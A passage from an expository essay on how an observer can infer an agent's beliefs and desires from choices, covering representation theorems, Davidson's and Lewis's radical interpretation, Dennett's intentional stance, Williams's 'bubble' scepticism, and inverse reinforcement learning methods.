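| Carrying the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
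| Leaving it at home | −30 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Winning the theatre ticket | 100 | 100 | 10 | 190 |

On both descriptions, Martin's expected utility is −1 for carrying the umbrella, −1.5 for leaving it at home, and 5 for a bet that pays the ticket if it rains. The rescaled Martin agrees with Ines about the weather and minds getting wet no more than she does, but he finds umbrellas a nuisance mainly on dry days and places little value on a theatre ticket when it rains. Martin's choices among bets can distinguish him from Ines, but not from his rescaled counterpart.

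Watching him respond to evidence wouldn't help either. Suppose he thinks dark clouds are four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. When he sees dark clouds, Bayes' rule multiplies his odds of rain by four on either description. In both, the terms for rain grow fourfold relative to the terms for dry weather, so the two descriptions still predict the same choices. The onlooker would learn how much weight he gives to clouds, but not how likely he thought rain was before he saw them.

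Some of the rescaled utilities are ordinary, since an umbrella is more of a nuisance on a dry day. Economists can allow for this by treating "carrying an umbrella in the rain" and "carrying an umbrella in the dry" as separate outcomes, each with a fixed value. However, Savage's proof requires the person to rank acts that deliver any outcome in any state, including an act that delivers "carrying an umbrella in the rain" on a dry day. It is hard to know what it would mean to prefer such an act.

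The rescaling assumes that Martin can't affect the weather. The economist Jacques Drèze showed that when people can influence which state comes about, their choices may reveal more about their beliefs and values separately. An onlooker could also ask Martin whether he expects rain, or see whether he is surprised when it comes. She might reject the rescaled description because it implies that he has such odd feelings about theatre tickets, but she would then be relying on a principle of charity rather than on his choices.

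### Whether the numbers describe anything in the agent

In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the numbers can also be changed in a different way. He kept the utilities the same and replaced each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Martin's belief in rain becomes 1.45 and his belief in dry weather 9.55. These add up to 11, which is more than the 10 that represents certainty, so they break a basic rule of probability. Martin does not maximise expected utility calculated with these numbers, but he does maximise a quantity that weights each utility by (b − 1)/9, and this leads to all the same choices.

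Zynda concluded that a theorem about preferences cannot by itself show that people really have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. One could reply that he has only changed the units, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and that neither scale is more correct. This reply is enough if we regard degrees of belief as a convenient summary of choices, but not if we regard them as states that cause choices, because whether those states combine as probabilities do is then a question about the mind.

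The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed in 1993 that the correct attribution of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the best sense of a person's preferences. Expected utility and Zynda's rule make sense of exactly the same preferences, so the case for expected utility has to rest on its being simpler or on another kind of evidence.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that real people's preferences often violate the axioms, and that the theorems then can't be used to attribute any beliefs or desires to them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a well-known case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected utility, they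 must think red more likely than black to make the first choice, and black more likely than red to make the second. No probabilities fit both choices, yet these people surely have beliefs about the urn.

A defender of the theorems can say that such people come close enough to satisfying the axioms, and attribute to them the beliefs and desires that fit most of their choices. This seems reasonable when the exceptions are slips. It is less convincing for Ellsberg's urn, because many people stand by both choices after someone has explained the conflict. The onlooker then has to decide which choices to treat as mistakes, and the beliefs she attributes can depend on what she decides.

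Meacham and Weisberg also object to defining belief and utility as whatever a representation theorem yields. If "Martin's degree of belief is 0.05" only summarises his preferences among bets, it can't explain why he would rather bet on a heart than on rain. The best reply is to treat bets as a way of measuring beliefs, much as the silver deposited by an electric current measures the current. The measurement can then go wrong, as it does for Aumann's husband, and other evidence can correct it. This gives the theorems a more modest role, but it is enough for most of an onlooker's purposes.

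### Working back from a walk

People rarely offer bets to a stranger crossing a campus, yet they readily say both what he wants and what he believes. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that they do this by working backwards from the action to the mental states behind it. The food-truck model applies the same idea to belief and desire together. In outline, it uses Bayes' rule as follows:

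Pr(belief, desire given the walk) ∝ Pr(the walk given belief, desire) × Pr(belief, desire).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that a student with that belief and desire would take the walk, if he usually but not always chose the best step. The second is the prior, the probability of that combination before anyone saw him move.

The walk is more informative than a decision about an umbrella because the student's beliefs change along the way. Once he rounds the building he can see the Lebanese truck, so the onlooker knows what he believes about the far parking spot. If he turns back, he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese. His liking for Mexican food is harder to measure, because the Mexican truck never appears. Suppose the detour lowers the value of his trip by 10 units. A 50 percent chance of a meal he would like 24 units more would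 justify it, and so would a 20 percent chance of one he would like 60 units more, because each raises the value he expects by 12.

The model averages over all such combinations, giving more weight to those that the prior and the walk make likely. Its answers depend on its nearly uniform prior, on the small, equal penalty it gives each step, and on its assumption that a meal is worth the same wherever the trucks are parked. Even a program that only needs to infer a belief has to average over possible desires. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this by having a language model propose the possible beliefs and goals and estimate the probabilities. The program can handle situations for which nobody has written a model by hand, but its conclusions then depend on the language model's estimates of what people are likely to want and do.

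Baker and colleagues tested how closely people's judgements follow such a calculation by varying the buildings, the student's starting point, his path and the number of trucks. The scenarios fell into seven broad types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. When the researchers averaged the results within each type, the model's correlation with human judgements was 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

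These figures are less impressive than they look. Judgements of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model's predictions about individual scenarios added nothing once the researchers controlled for type. So the excellent fit for desires comes mainly from predicting the differences between seven types of scenario. Judgements of belief varied more with the details of the scene, but the model's predictions correlated only weakly with that variation (0.28 after controlling for type). A much cruder formula, based only on whether the student moved towards or away from each truck, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), but did considerably worse on desires (0.62 against 0.91).

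A second experiment gives better evidence that people reason about the agent's mind. Baker and colleagues told participants that an agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and would search until he found the best food cart that was open. Participants had to work out from his path which cart stood in each of three places. In one scenario he sees the cart to the north, goes on until he can see the one to the west, and then returns to the north without checking the east.

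If the northern cart had been Afghan and open, he would not have gone on. If he had still hoped for Afghan food after looking west, he would have checked the east. So the Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, and the cart he returned to must be Burmese. Most participants reached the same conclusion about where the carts stood. Across all the scenarios, the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a formula based on movement alone. The task was easier than the first experiment in one respect, because the participants already knew what the agent wanted.

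### Tennis players who want to win

If an onlooker knows what someone wants, she can often work out what they believe. If she had known that Ines would lose 3 by getting wet, she could have divided 1.5 by 3 to find Ines's degree of belief in rain, without offering any bets. Professional tennis is close to this case, because an onlooker can reasonably assume that the players want to win.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, analysed whether leading professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body. They wanted to recover the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction was to land in, and how likely he was to win the rally if it did. A server who often chooses one direction in a given situation presumably thinks it gives him a good chance of winning the point. As Rawat and Rust point out, the inference depends on knowing the reward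 and on restricting the form these beliefs can take. Without that restriction, there would be far too many beliefs to estimate, since the model has 324 combinations of the score and the directions of the last two first serves.

The estimated beliefs differed from the actual odds. The researchers calculated that Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, but could have won 91.5 percent by choosing serve directions according to the actual odds, if Djokovic had not adapted. The difference is so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises his chance of winning the game from 50 to 62.3 percent. Anderson and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than from poor decisions given those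 beliefs.

But "wanting to win" could mean wanting to win each serve, each point or the whole game, and the researchers fitted a separate model for each. They nearly always rejected the game model, because it implied that servers' beliefs were too pessimistic compared with the actual odds. The point model usually fitted best. So the researchers decided what servers were pursuing partly by assuming how accurate their beliefs ought to be. The models may also leave out other things that players care about. If a player avoids serving in one direction because it hurts his shoulder, he will seem to underestimate his chances there.

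Researchers also disagree about whether the servers are making mistakes at all. According to game theory, a server who mixes directions optimally should be equally likely to win the point whichever direction he picks. Otherwise, he would do better to use one direction more often. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and reported that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to treating the whole service game as a series of connected decisions, where earlier studies had treated each point separately. If they are wrong about this, much of the evidence for false beliefs disappears.

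### Whether beliefs are harder to infer than desires

The food-truck model predicted people's judgements of belief less well than those of desire. Baker and colleagues had reported the same difference in 2011, apparently from the same data. They suggested that actions often point directly at what a person wants. A thirsty person reaches for a glass, but no movement shows as clearly what she believes is in it. They also noted that infants can infer goals at five months, but children do not reliably understand false beliefs until about four years. Richardson, Baker and colleagues later showed a short film to children aged three to six, and their results suggest that young children spontaneously infer desires from it.

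These studies compare a model with people, or examine when children begin to make such inferences. To test whether inferred beliefs are less accurate, researchers need agents whose beliefs and desires they already know. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, appear to do this. They instructed a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". They trained other programs to infer both from the characters' behaviour. These programs identified the motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by guessing.

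But the nine belief systems are the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". They describe what a character values and which rules it respects, not what it believes about the world. So the experiment compares two kinds of motive and doesn't show that beliefs are harder to infer than desires. The characters also didn't always act on their instructions. When a warden offered one "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the warden to the authorities. The researchers think this probably reflects Llama's safety training. An observer can't be expected to infer an alignment from behaviour that the alignment didn't produce.

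*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, because its simulated agents have beliefs in the ordinary sense. They walk to places such as lecture rooms and restaurants, and some of them falsely believe that certain places are closed. Doering and colleagues trained a program on walks labelled with the agent's true beliefs and preferences, then tested whether it could infer both from unlabelled walks. It was poor at finding the false beliefs, scoring 33 percent on a measure that falls both when the program misses a false belief and when it reports one that isn't there. Removing the part of the program that represented beliefs changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the part that represented preferences made its predictions much worse.

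One reason may be that false beliefs were rare, since each agent was wrong about at most five of the 24 places. The program also had an advantage over someone watching real people, because the simulated agents never changed their tastes. Its main clue to an agent's beliefs was that the agent had stopped visiting a place it used to like. A real person who stops going to a favourite café may think it has closed or may have tired of the coffee. Because the agents' tastes were fixed, a change in their habits was much better evidence of a change in belief.

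## Principles for choosing among interpretations

Martin's choices among bets fit both the ordinary description of him and the rescaled one. To reject the rescaled description, an onlooker must rely on a view about what people tend to want. Several philosophers have tried to state such views as principles of interpretation. They disagree about whether these principles only help us find out what someone wants or are also part of what makes it true that he wants it.

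### Davidson and the principle of charity

Davidson approached the problem through language. In a 1973 essay, he described "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter has to understand a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. In this example, the interpreter can tell only which sentences the speaker, Kurt, accepts as true, and when. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry. Whether he accepts the sentence depends on both what the words mean and what he believes about the weather, so the interpreter could take the words to mean that it is raining and Kurt to be right, or take them to mean that it is dry and Kurt to be wrong every time.

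Davidson's solution was to hold the beliefs fixed and solve for the meanings. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs, and concludes that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. This assumption, called the principle of charity, covers desires too, since Davidson wanted a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

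Davidson based the principle on the argument that a person can be wrong about something only if he is right about a good deal else, not on evidence that most people are well informed. If someone seemed to believe that food trucks grow on trees, speak Latin and are smaller than ants, we would conclude that he was not thinking about food trucks.

Charity gives bad results when applied crudely. Suppose the student walks to the far side of campus on a day when the Lebanese truck has not come. If the onlooker attributes the most accurate beliefs possible to him, she will say that he knew the truck was absent and wanted the exercise. It is much more likely that he wanted lunch and expected the truck to be there because it had been there the day before.

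In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity" as an alternative to charity. It tells the interpreter to make the connections between a person's beliefs, his desires and the world as much like her own as she can. She can therefore attribute to him the mistakes she would have made in his place, whereas charity favours interpretations on which he is right. The two principles can also lead to different conclusions about desires. If a man lights a cigarette at a bus stop, a charitable interpreter has to look for something good that he wants, but an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can say that he craves nicotine.

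### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) poses a larger problem about a man called Karl. The data are all the physical facts about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, his physical history, and how all of this would have gone in other circumstances. The unknowns are his beliefs and desires, as expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

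Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He was not proposing a method for finding out about real people, and nobody could ever have all these data. He proposed six constraints, which he took from our common-sense theory of persons.

1. **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to. Lewis's refined version is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Some shared way of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Similarly, some shared basic values should lead from our beliefs to our desires and from his beliefs to his. The match is only approximate, because upbringing makes a difference. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.
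2. **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could behave at a given moment, the one he takes should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement. That Karl's fingers follow a certain path is behaviour, but that he signs a cheque is already partly an interpretation.
3. **Truthfulness.** Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" in his language means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, believes that others want the same, and believes that there is a lion when he hears it.
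4. **Generativity.** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
5. **Manifestation.** What Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires but did not see how to state it.
6. **The triangle principle.** Karl has the same beliefs and desires whichever language we express them in. If one of his sentences means the same as one of ours, he believes what they express to the same degree.

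Lewis preferred to start with charity and rationalization, using them to determine all of Karl's beliefs and desires and treating Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain. The other constraints would then determine what Karl's words mean. Lewis thought Davidson's approach relied too much on language. Starting with beliefs and desires also suits animals and infants better, since they want things but cannot tell us so.

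Rationalization is needed because the same movements would also fit an agent who consistently fails to do what would satisfy his desires. The computer scientists Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later turned this possibility into a theorem about reward functions. Rationalization can, however, conflict with charity. A compulsive thief steals scarves she never wears. We can interpret her as acting rationally on an odd desire for scarves, or as having ordinary desires and acting irrationally. Lewis accepted that in such a case there may be several equally good compromises and no fact about which is correct.

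David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" asks how we could work out the attitudes of a person called Karl. Lewis would not accept that two different interpretations of those attitudes could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a "credo", and it expresses his confidence without giving an argument for it.

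In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he should have interpreted human beings in general instead of Karl in isolation. He compared Karl with a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defect in one machine changes what this state does, the state still stores that number, because it does so in other machines of the same model. Likewise, Karl may want fame although nothing in his behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people. An interpretation that perfectly fits everything Karl does could therefore still be wrong about him.

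### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can predict it from the thing's physical make-up, or from what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also take the "intentional stance", treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and expecting it to act accordingly. According to Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system, a thing with beliefs and desires (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

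A lectern fails this test because we already knew it would stay where it is without saying that it wants to. Other cases pass, some more easily than others.

We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that it is at 18, and therefore turns on the heating. This predicts correctly, but so does the simpler rule that the switch closes below 20 degrees. Dennett was still willing to call a thermostat a minimal intentional system, because he saw no sharp line between simple devices and people. Its "beliefs" would be very unspecific, since the same device could also control the temperature of a bath.

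Someone playing against a chess program cannot work through its calculations during the game, but she can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. If only one move saves its queen, it will probably make that move. Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of that program stated this aim, but Dennett held that the attribution could still be correct.

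In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle, competing with a human to predict what will happen at a house. Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation, and he cannot understand how the human did it so easily. The human's prediction would also still be correct if the car took a different route, even though countless particles would then follow different paths.

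In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to explain what the Martian misses. He printed a row of black squares as a grid of dots and changed some of the dots at random. Unless too many dots are changed, "five black squares, with these exceptions" is a shorter description than a list of all the dots. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than such a list. "He wants Lebanese food" is likewise a short description of 200 lunches, even if it gets a few of them wrong. Unlike a list of those lunches, it also predicts the next one.

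### Whether a useful pattern is enough

Critics accused Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that talk of desires is useful but describes nothing real. If all it takes for the student to want something is that others can predict his behaviour by assuming he wants it, then what he wants seems to depend on who is predicting him and what they find useful.

Dennett replied that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that an interpreter can overlook one or misdescribe it. He called his position a mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair really has a centre of gravity, and engineers can be wrong about where it is, but nobody would find it by taking the chair apart. According to *Interpretivism*, he also rejected a more relativist view, on which asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether that person has style.

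Dennett's appeal to patterns is a good answer to the charge that interpreters invent desires. It is less satisfying for anyone who thinks, as Davidson did, that a desire causes the action it explains, because Dennett's patterns, like revealed preferences, may not cause actions. Block's look-up robot also shows every pattern that a person does, so it has desires by Dennett's test.

List keeps the test, but treats success in predicting or explaining a system from the intentional stance as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive, but does not give them that ability. On this view, the look-up robot would pass the test without being an agent, like someone who obtained a licence by fraud and cannot drive.

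Computer scientists can use the test without settling this dispute. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea in 2024 to measure how goal-directed a system is. Their measure depends on how well one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues some utility function.

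### Karl and the void

All these proposals assume that the agent is more or less rational. But a rational agent can have very strange beliefs and desires. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, developed an argument of this kind that Lewis had sketched in the 1980s.

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them. He hits it. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world. On a deviant interpretation, he believes that the world is normal within a few hundred miles of him, a region Williams calls his "bubble", and that nothing exists beyond it. On this interpretation, he wants to be rich in a world like that and would not care about money in an ordinary one.

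Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in his chair is worth 7 to Karl whether the world is ordinary or has a void outside. On the usual interpretation, catching the money is worth 10 to him in the ordinary world and nothing in the other.

| | Ordinary world | Void outside the bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interpretation: probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Usual interpretation: value of hitting the seesaw | 10 | 0 |
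| Deviant interpretation: probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Deviant interpretation: value of hitting the seesaw | 0 | 10 |

On both interpretations, hitting the seesaw has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0, or 9.9. This is more than 7, so Karl hits it.

The onlooker also cannot tell the interpretations apart by showing Karl new evidence. The two worlds are exactly alike inside the bubble, which contains everything Karl could perceive or directly affect. Whatever he sees is therefore equally likely in both, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 under each interpretation.

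Possible worlds belong to the same group if nothing Karl could perceive or do would distinguish them. Williams proved that any two interpretations of Karl predict the same choices after any evidence if they agree on the total probability and average value of every group, even if they spread his beliefs and desires very differently within each group.

We can even leave the distribution within each group unspecified. On this third interpretation, Karl has beliefs and desires about his immediate surroundings and none about anything further away. He wants the banknotes in his hand, but has never had a thought about distant stars or the early universe. This is in some ways harder to dismiss than the void interpretation, because it attributes nothing bizarre to him, only much less than we would.

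The size of the bubble depends on what we count as perceiving and acting. If Karl literally sees the stars, the bubble has to include them. If, strictly speaking, he perceives only coloured shapes and does no more than try to move, the bubble shrinks until it contains little but his own mind. In Williams's view, everyone faces some version of this problem.

The general result assumes that an action's value is the average value of the worlds in which Karl performs it, weighted by their probability given that he does. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, on which Karl should consider how likely each background condition is, such as a void outside, and what his action would bring about under each. Lewis's original argument, which swapped worlds one pair at a time, fails on this theory. Suppose Karl is as likely to hit the seesaw as to stay in his chair, and we swap only the two worlds in which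 he hits it. The probability of a void becomes 0.5, and the causal value of hitting the seesaw falls to 5, so he should stay in his chair. But Williams showed that if we swap the background conditions as a whole, as in the table, even causal decision theory predicts the same choices.

### Ways to rule out the void

Lewis responded by adding constraints on what people can believe and desire. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, divides Lewis's later theory into principles of fit, which match beliefs and desires to the typical causes and effects of a person's inner states, and principles of humanity, which choose among interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis's principles of humanity are broader than Grandy's. They create a presumption against three kinds of attribution:

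- basic desires that make no sense to us, such as a craving for a saucer of mud;
- unreasonable expectations, such as that the unobserved parts of the world are quite unlike the observed parts;
- unnatural contents.

When interpretations fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that gives the agent more natural beliefs and desires. The content of a belief or desire is natural, roughly, if we can define it briefly in terms of the basic properties that physicists study. Philosophers' standard example of an unnatural property is "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We should interpret a jeweller as expecting the next one to be green, even though "grue" fits her experience just as well. Similarly, we should say that a man wants a long life, not that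 he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

Naturalness counts against a desire for money that holds only if there is a void a few hundred miles away. It counts less against the belief in the void, because "nothing exists beyond those hills" is a fairly simple belief. The presumption against unreasonable expectations seems to count more against that belief. Elliott thinks commentators have paid too much attention to naturalness, which was only one of several factors for Lewis. Williams adds that naturalness is hard to apply to thoughts if they are not built from parts as sentences are.

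*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2020) proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes him most rational, where being rational takes more than having consistent beliefs and acting in ways that serve his desires. The agent must also have good reasons for those beliefs and desires. Interpreting Karl as believing in the void makes him consistent, but his evidence does not justify that belief.

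As Williams (2021) explains in a summary of the book, this covers only beliefs and desires. What Karl perceives and intends comes first, and depends on biological function. The shape of the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because the strip's function is to bend as the temperature changes, and Williams thinks human perception represents things in roughly the same way.

The fuller notion of rationality works well against the void interpretation, but it is less clear that it rules out the one on which Karl has no attitudes about distant things, since having no view on something is not obviously irrational. Another drawback is that Williams treats facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as a basic part of the theory, in addition to the physical facts. We also know these standards mainly from the human case. To interpret an alien in the same way, we would need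 an account of what is rational for a mind like that, which Williams says we do not have. Similarly, wanting Lewis's saucer of mud may be unintelligible in a person but sensible in some other creature.

Williams also mentions a more drastic response, inspired by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. If there is no world beyond experience, the interpretations do not differ, because there is nothing beyond his experience for Karl to be right or wrong about. Few philosophers would adopt this view just to solve the problem.

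### When two interpretations tie

We can understand all these principles in two ways. They may guide us to what an agent wants, where this is a fact independent of the principles, as the assumption that common illnesses are likelier than rare ones guides a doctor to a diagnosis. Or they may help make an attribution true, as the rules of chess help make a position checkmate.

If the principles are evidence, we need a reason to think they are reliable. An onlooker might point out that people who were wrong about most things would not survive for long, or that people's own reports usually confirm what charity suggests. The deviant Karl is then unlikely, though she cannot strictly rule him out. If two interpretations tie, at most one of them is correct, and she does not know which. She may be able to find out in another way. For instance, if a desire is a state of the brain's reward system, neuroscientists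 might settle a question that the student's choice of lunch left open.

On the other reading, which Lewis, Davidson and Dennett all accept in some form, the principles need no such support, because wanting something is, at least in part, being correctly interpretable as wanting it. If two interpretations are tied on the onlooker's records, that still means only that she doesn't know enough, since the correct interpretation must also fit facts she hasn't observed, such as where the student would go if the trucks swapped places. But if they remain tied once all such facts are included, no further fact settles which one is correct.

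Lewis suggested that we can attribute to such a person only what the tied interpretations agree on, or everything that any of them attributes. Suppose that on one of the best interpretations the compulsive thief wants the scarves, that on another she wants the thrill, and that on both she wants to stay out of prison. Under the first policy we can say only that she wants to stay out of prison, while under the second we can add that she wants the scarves and the thrill. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett similarly accepted that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same life, each with its own exceptions, without there having to be a deeper fact that makes one of them right.

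Some indeterminacy about a thief's motives is acceptable, but the bubble case would produce far more. If the usual interpretation of Karl and the deviant ones fit the principles equally well, there would be no fact about whether he has ever thought about the stars. Anyone who holds that the principles make attributions true therefore needs principles strong enough to break the tie. Someone who treats them as evidence can accept the tie, but has to say what independent fact they are evidence of, and why an interpretation that makes the agent mostly right and fairly like us should be more likely to match it.

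## How inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward function

Each method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) computes a reward function from recorded actions by combining a model of behaviour with a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. An onlooker choosing between two interpretations of a walk also needs such a rule, but the designers of an IRL program have to state theirs exactly.

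Engineers studied the problem first. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given rule for controlling a machine is the best possible by some measure, a question now called inverse optimal control. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), he solved it for systems with a single input. Economists studied the problem separately. In 1987 John Rust examined when the maintenance manager of a bus company replaced engines, and estimated the costs that would explain his decisions. Rust's approach, dynamic discrete choice, extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences of choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it. They hoped to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well.

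### Rewards that make a policy the best one

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent always takes a best action. In the simplest case, the program is given the environment and the agent's whole policy, and the reward R depends only on the state. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state under the agent's policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state. The condition for the policy to be optimal follows in three steps.

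1. The value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. The immediate reward is the same either way, because it depends on the state the agent is already in. So only the next state matters, and the condition is P*V ≥ PₐV for every action a.
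3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In words, the action the agent chooses in each state leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to.

We can apply the condition to a small map with an office, two trucks and a final state in which lunch is over. Only the trucks carry reward, and the student always goes from the office to the Lebanese truck. The condition then requires only that the Lebanese truck's reward be at least as large as the Korean truck's. Rewards of 50 and 20 satisfy it, but so do 21 and 20, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

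To choose among these, Ng and Russell compared the value of the agent's action in each state with that of the next best one. They chose the reward function that maximizes the total difference, within fixed limits on each reward and with a penalty for large rewards. If the limits are −10 and 10 and the penalty is small, the program gives the Lebanese truck 10 and the Korean truck −10. These rewards imply that the student dislikes Korean food as much as he likes Lebanese, although his walks show only which he prefers. If the penalty is large, the program gives both trucks zero.

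Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined this margin rule in 2006, so that the agent's policy must outscore another policy by a larger margin the more the two differ. But both versions assume that the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. If the student goes to the Korean truck on three days out of ten, and we assume he always takes the best action, the only possible explanation is that the two trucks are exactly tied.

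### Copying a driver without learning what she wants

The next method does not require finding the right reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver cares about keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb, not changing lanes too often and so on. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not think they could say how much weight to give each of these.

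They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, with unknown weights. A policy's feature counts are the discounted totals of each feature that it can be expected to produce:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The value of a policy is then the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by that feature's weight. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. A program that matches the driver's feature counts will do as well as she does by her own standards, even if it never recovers her weights.

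To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the driver outscores it by the most. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and looks for new weights under which the driver outscores every policy on the list. It stops when no weights let her outscore them all by more than a small amount ε. Mixing the listed policies, by choosing one at random at the start of each trip, then gives feature counts within ε of hers.

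Each set of weights in this procedure distinguishes the driver's behaviour from the program's earlier attempts. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes it as a classifier, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Suppose the features of the student's lunch are Lebanese food and sunshine. A program that sends a robot to the far truck as often as he goes there matches him on both features without having to determine which of them he wanted.

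The guarantee also does not depend on the driver's skill. Abbeel and Ng assumed that she tries to maximise her reward, but not that she succeeds. If she falls short, the program matches her performance, including whatever she does badly.

### A prior over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule. The behavioural model allows for mistakes. The probability of an action grows with its value,

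π(a given s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting perfectly from then on, and σ says how noisy the choice is. When σ is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best action. When it is very large, the agent chooses almost at random.

Suppose the student goes to the Lebanese truck on 7 days out of 10, σ is 10, and three hypotheses have equal prior probability: the trip to the Lebanese truck is worth the same to him as the trip to the Korean one, 10 more, or 20 more. Under these hypotheses, the probability that he chooses the Lebanese truck on any one day is 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, respectively. After the ten lunches, the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses are about 25, 56 and 18 percent. A program that must return a single answer can take the most probable hypothesis, but the three probabilities together show how uncertain that answer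 is.

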